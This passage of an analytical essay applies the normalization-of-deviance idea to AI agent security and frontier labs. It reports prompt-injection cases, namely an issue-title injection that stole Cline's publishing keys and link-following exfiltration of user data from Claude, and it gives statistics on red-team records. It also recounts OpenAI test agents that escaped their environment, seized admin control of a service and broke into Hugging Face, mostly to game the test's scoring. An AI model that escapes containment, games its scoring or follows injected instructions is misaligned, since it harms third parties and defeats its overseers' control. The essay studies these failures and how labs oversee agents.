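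Malicious attacks were rarer and did limited damage. The makers of Cline, another coding agent, used an AI model to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on their public code page. The researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the model run an attacker's code, and that the attacker could then steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. He told the company, which did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version. Cline's users escaped serious harm because the attacker held back and only installed an extra program, an AI assistant called OpenClaw. In another case, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link them to a new email address, though Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection.

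Willison's view changed during the year. In April, Lenny's Newsletter summarized his view that prompt injection was unsolved and would probably lead to an AI Challenger disaster. In May he wrote that the disaster still hadn't happened, and in August that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year. *Coding is solved* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that by 16 November, when he recorded another interview, he thought prompt injection might be solved, which he had believed impossible. The index to that interview on Willison's blog lists a segment called "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection".

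That is one well-informed observer's judgement, and companies do not always disclose how attackers got in. In the year's best-known AI security failure, OpenAI's own agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. That was a different kind of failure because no outsider had injected the instructions.

### What a clean record can show

A short clean record proves little. If every run has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

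The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger disaster. That record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 percent per flight. Working engineers gave Feynman a rate of 1 in 100. At that rate, NASA had a 79 percent chance of getting through those 24 flights safely, so its success was very weak evidence about whether the engineers were right.

A thousand agent runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a company that starts 10,000 runs a day would expect about 30 failures daily.

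Even this limit holds only if future runs resemble past ones, and an attacker has good reason to make them different. Suppose one web page in a million contains wording that takes over a particular agent. A thousand runs on ordinary pages would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds the wording can show it to as many agents as possible, and the failure rate on those runs could be close to 100 percent.

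Deliberate attacks are therefore a more informative test than ordinary use. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. Anthropic commissioned a wider range of attacks from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios on Claude Code in July 2026. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newer models in auto mode.

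| Clean record | Number | Highest failure rate compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flights before Challenger | 24 | 12% |
| Agent runs in ordinary use (hypothetical) | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Attempts on Irarrázaval's assistant | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Trajectory Labs, counted by attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Trajectory Labs, counted by scenario | 72 | 4% |

The last two rows differ because repeated attempts at one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. If they always do, Trajectory Labs had 72 independent results rather than 720, and the limit is ten times as high. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

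In August, Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he says works 80 percent of the time. The agent downloads and unpacks an archive, then runs code that looks harmless but loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command. The safeguard made things worse, as did the faulty alarm at the Wisconsin airfield in Sagan's history of nuclear close calls.

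A reader pointed out to Willison that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed an attacker's instructions, and Willison agreed. Rehberger's attack therefore doesn't contradict the result from Trajectory Labs, but it shows how an attacker can succeed against an agent that tested well by trying something the test didn't include.

A clean record may also reflect a lack of attackers. In August 2025, on Last Week in AWS's *AI's Security Crisis*, Willison said he had not yet seen criminals use prompt injection. He thought too few people had connected agents to anything valuable enough to attack. If so, criminals held off because they had little to gain, and they would have more to gain as companies gave agents more access.

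Still, a period without a major attack is some evidence that such attacks are unlikely. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the chance of a major attack in any half-year is 50 percent or 5 percent. After two half-years without one, the 5 percent figure would be about 3.6 times as likely to be right as the 50 percent figure. Willison was right to count his failed predictions against himself. Rehberger's objection applies when people go further and treat the absence of major attacks as a measure of how well the agents would withstand one.

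### How well the comparison with NASA fits

NASA's engineers grew used to damage they could see, whereas Rehberger describes people growing confident because nothing happens. This second process is simpler and needs no formal review.

Willison summarizes the normalization of deviance as organizations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards", which is closer to the corner-cutting that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. His own behaviour also fits her theory poorly. He knew that running agents with full control of his computer was unsafe and did it anyway, whereas the booster engineers believed they had measured the danger.

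Vaughan studied one organization whose members reviewed the same part together for years, whereas Rehberger describes an industry of many vendors and users who never meet. They may share beliefs about speed and convenience, which would resemble Vaughan's culture of production, but they don't form a single work group whose decisions a researcher could trace. Luu (2015) had already applied her idea this broadly to software in *Normalization of deviance*, which relied on anecdotes from his own career to argue that the phenomenon was common in software companies.

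Gradual change does seem to occur among individual users. Willison had long distinguished vibe coding, which means accepting AI-written code with little or no review, from the careful use of agents by professionals. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, published in May 2026, he described a "disturbing realization" that the two were converging in his own work (Willison, 2026). This happened even though he had been warning about normalization for months.

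How vendors repair their products is closer to what Vaughan found. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, to prevent attackers from making it visit an address containing private data. The researcher Ayush Paul noticed that Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. He built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following such links. Superhuman also fixed the flaw in its email assistant.

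These repairs are sensible, but each blocks only one route of attack, and a lack of incidents afterward can make the whole system look safer than it is. Undamaged flights after an O-ring fix misled NASA's engineers in the same way. To show that vendors are normalizing the danger, however, a researcher would need to know what the vendors first considered unacceptable and whether they later accepted it. Vaughan could learn this from NASA's review documents, but researchers cannot learn it from published attacks and product warnings.

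Removing human checks, which Rehberger treats as a symptom of normalization, does not always reduce safety. Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid developers worked with Claude Code and each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused, while auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the commands. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and people may be less careful on a paid task than with their own files. But the gap is large, and Willison accepts the main point, that people who must click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. In this case normalization happened while the human check was still in place, as it did with the train drivers who were used to caution signals.

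### When accepting the risk is reasonable

Many agent users would reply that they know the risk and accept it because the benefit is large. By January 2026 Willison was writing less than a tenth of his code by hand. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, makes a similar argument about Lockdown Mode, which he says is "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful. He recommends it to people who face higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

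This can be a good argument. Suppose an agent saves a programmer $20,000 of work a year, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that an attack wipes a laptop, at a cost of $5,000. The expected loss is $250 a year, so the agent is worth using. But if the same agent holds the keys for publishing a popular program, and an attack would cost the program's users $10 million, the same 5 percent chance means an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Most of that loss would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, as could have happened to Cline's users.

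A company that deliberately accepts the risk of using an AI agent needs to estimate the possible damage and who would suffer it, and should repeat the estimate whenever it gives the agent more access. Drift is more likely when a company approves an agent that can read public web pages, later connects it to email and payment systems, and still relies on the original approval.

It also helps to write down in advance what evidence would change the decision. NASA had a predicted maximum for O-ring erosion but kept flying after a ring exceeded it. A company using agents could decide beforehand to withdraw a permission if a certain kind of attack succeeds, and to restore it only after fixing the cause. If such an attack succeeds and the company changes the rule instead, outsiders would have good reason to suspect drift.

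## Whether frontier AI labs are normalizing warning signs

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have seen their models misbehave in tests and have carried on developing them. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's concept to AI and argue that these labs are predisposed to drift toward failure as NASA did. In their view, a lab can complete every safety process and still drift, because the drift happens inside those processes.

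### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with Three Mile Island and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Drawing on Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, they identify four mechanisms in these cases and look for them in AI development.

| Mechanism | Closest cause in Vaughan's account | Evidence offered about AI labs |
|---|---|---|
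| Production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle | Culture of production | Rivalry between labs, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from prior success: taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Production of culture | Labs treat benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence that a model is safe |
| Structural secrecy | Structural secrecy | Safety staff, product teams and leaders work with different information; safety researchers have resigned in protest |
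| Erosion of independent oversight | None, though Vaughan criticized the weakness of NASA's safety staff | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The list leaves out much of what Vaughan meant by the production of culture, especially the role of precedent. Barkett and colleagues mainly describe the conditions around a work group. Outsiders can observe these conditions without knowing what the group decided. A lab could face intense competition and weak regulation, and its staff could still treat every anomaly as serious.

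Their evidence is uneven. They claim that people who urge caution about AI now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. But three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, too early to cover how labs handle today's models. They also cite departures such as Jan Leike's as evidence of structural secrecy. Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making models behave as intended, resigned in 2024, saying that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. His complaint suggests that OpenAI's leaders had heard the concerns and disagreed, which is closer to Perrow's point about power.

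The word "erosion" also fits Boeing better than AI. Over decades, the US aviation regulator came to rely on Boeing employees for much of its certification work, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. Frontier labs, by contrast, have largely regulated themselves from the start. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disputed case that would fit better. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

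Barkett and colleagues expect little from new rules alone, because people at NASA were following the rules. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of managers responsible for release dates, and to have the power to halt a release. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing. Outside bodies that the labs do not fund would test models and publish the results, and staff could report incidents anonymously and without blame. A lab would also need positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release. NASA never fully tried this kind of independent oversight, so the shuttle programme can't show whether it works.

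They concede they have no "smoking gun". Resignations, rewritten safety policies and gaps between test scores and real behaviour would also occur in organizations "learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They add that people in AI are far more aware of such risks than NASA was at a comparable stage.

### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed public record of a lab's response to warning signs concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit security flaws. The agents left their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, most often to learn how to trick the test's automatic scoring. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI gave the dates of three earlier occasions when its staff had noticed something wrong.

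In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the internal software service that hosted the board crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They shut the service down, cancelled the agents' access and closed the routes they had found. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

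Vaughan's five steps, from a signal of danger to a launch, match these events only in part:

| Step | Late May | 27 June | 5–7 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal appears | Documented | Documented: security alert | Documented: crash and second alert |
| An official act acknowledges that the risk has gone up | Unknown | Unknown | Documented: OpenAI opens a security incident |
| Engineers review the evidence | Unknown | Partly documented: responders trace the alert to the test | Partly documented: responders find the takeover, but leaders miss the importance of the message board |
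| An official act accepts the risk | Unknown | Partly documented: staff advise that the run need not stop | Partly documented: OpenAI restarts the tests after repairs |
| Work continues | Documented | Documented | Documented |

This is a clear example of structural secrecy, in which leaders can miss information without anyone hiding it from them. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI reports that on 5 July neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders in charge of detection and response.

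Vaughan's "production of culture" is much harder to find. In 1985 NASA cited a 1984 approval to justify accepting worse O-ring damage. OpenAI's leaders could hardly have used the June decision as a precedent in this way if they did not know what the agents had been doing. The people who responded on 5 July also treated the takeover as a fault to repair, not as an acceptable condition. Only six weeks passed between the first sighting and the restart, compared with more than four years between the first O-ring erosion in flight and the Challenger launch.

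The pattern may go back further. An OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped test environments before and that "we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Fixing the flaw behind each escape and carrying on would resemble how NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue. But the remark comes from one anonymous person, and it doesn't show that OpenAI had ever considered such escapes a reason to stop.

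Other signals reached nobody at the time. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's staff never read this evidence, so they could not have grown used to it, unlike NASA's engineers, who had examined the damaged rings.

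Almost everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the safety organization Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and took no payment. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, and that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation from their review. They established that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, but not why staff had let the tests continue in June. Vaughan used NASA's internal records to answer that sort of question.

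### Whether managers knowingly took the risk

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

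In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) argues that OpenAI was greedy and made a bad choice, and that its management should be replaced. He compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank critics alleged Ford had knowingly left unsafe to save money. His explanation is the "amoral calculator" one that Vaughan set out to test at NASA.

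Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed case in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They count 64 days from the first sighting to the shutdown of the last copy of the model, and list the points at which OpenAI could have stopped. They urge investigators to begin with these decisions, because talk of "rogue" agents helps the company defend itself. Their entry for 27 June makes the staff look worse than the evidence supports. It mentions roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, but METR and Redwood counted those agents between 7 and 13 July. The on-call staff had not seen activity on that scale when they gave their advice.

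The emails are stronger evidence because they show that executives had heard about the gap in monitoring, so structural secrecy can't explain their reply. But the executives had been warned about monitoring, not told that agents would attack another company, and they may have thought the existing safeguards were good enough. The release schedule is also only a partial motive, because the agents behind most of the break-in ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Deadlines for other models may still have determined the pace of all its testing.

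In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". Executives could be at fault for such negligence even if nobody at OpenAI weighed the danger against the deadline.

Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about security even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). That history gives executives less excuse for not knowing. Vaughan's theory would also predict it, because people start to treat a warning as routine when they hear it for years without a disaster.

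*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times report, gives OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He also said it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. In that account, he does not address what the executives told the two employees.

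### Whether the break-in was a normal accident

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the break-in to complexity. It compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the founding of CERT, a team that coordinates responses to computer attacks, and a wider network of such teams developed over the next 15 years. The foundation wants similar institutions for AI agents and opposes banning whole categories of experiment. Perrow would redesign or abandon a system prone to such accidents, but the foundation replies that society may reasonably find the accidents a smaller burden than those remedies, and can learn from them.

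Hundreds of agents combined flaws that nobody knew about, which is the kind of complex interaction Perrow described. Tight coupling is harder to find, because staff had time to step in. They decided on 27 June that they did not need to stop the run, and they had another chance to stop it before the restart on 7 July. Staff had detected part of the activity and misjudged it, but the foundation's essay, published nine days before OpenAI released those dates, quotes an OpenAI executive who thought the agents had operated "undetected for weeks".

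Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and hold that known methods would have prevented this incident. But they do not consider the control of AI agents solved, and they expect today's methods to fall behind unless companies invest in better ones. They also admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

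They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how labs organize safety work. Company liability avoids part of Vaughan's objection to punishing individual managers, since it makes unsafe testing more expensive for whoever is in charge. It would also apply whether the managers had knowingly taken a risk, been careless or gradually come to accept the risk as normal.

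### Signs of learning

OpenAI's conduct after the break-in is hard to explain if it had simply become used to danger. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July, a day after making the connection. It paused some training, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It also gave outside investigators the agents' unedited reasoning, published the unflattering dates itself, and wrote that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

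Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is where Boisjoly thought it should have rested on the night before the Challenger launch.

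Still, OpenAI took these steps after a public break-in, when almost any company would have done something. NASA also tightened its procedures after the 1986 Challenger disaster, but it later normalized foam strikes.

A dispute in October gives a mixed picture of OpenAI's culture. The company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they recall that staff could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Now, they write, former colleagues are afraid to do either.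 The researchers have a stake in the dispute, but their praise for the earlier culture is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company had long ignored dissent.

Other labs have had similar failures. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and 杨 also lists Google. This makes it less likely that one reckless management team explains all the failures. Shared commercial pressure could have caused them, but so could a shared technical problem that none of the companies knew how to solve. To show normalization at the other labs, a researcher would need evidence that their staff had seen earlier warnings and accepted them.

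### What changes in safety policies could reveal

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell normalization from learning. Frontier labs publish and revise policies that describe which safeguards they will adopt as their models become more capable. Researchers would record whether each revision made a policy stricter or looser, and compare its date with the dates of safety incidents and of competitors' moves. A lab that is learning should revise its policy when new information about safety appears, while one that is normalizing danger should loosen its policy when competitors move and strengthen any clause that lets it adjust its safeguards to match theirs.

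The dates of safety policy revisions would prove little by themselves, because competitors release models so often. If rival labs together release three major models a month on average, at random times, the chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given revision is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 percent. Researchers would have to show that loosened rules follow releases more closely than would be expected by chance, and they have few revisions to study. For example, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and the second version in April 2025.

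The direction of a change can also mislead, because a lab may loosen a rule on good evidence that a danger is smaller than it feared. Researchers would need to check the lab's stated reason against what it knew at the time. Barkett and colleagues also suggest comparing the revisions with former employees' testimony. That would help researchers assess the reasons, though people who resign in protest are not typical of a lab's staff.

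Even a well-run version of the test could miss the kind of drift Vaughan found. It took place within NASA's launch procedures, so someone comparing successive editions of the rulebook would have noticed very little. OpenAI's decision on 27 June was likewise a judgement by the staff on call, and comparing published policies would not have revealed it.
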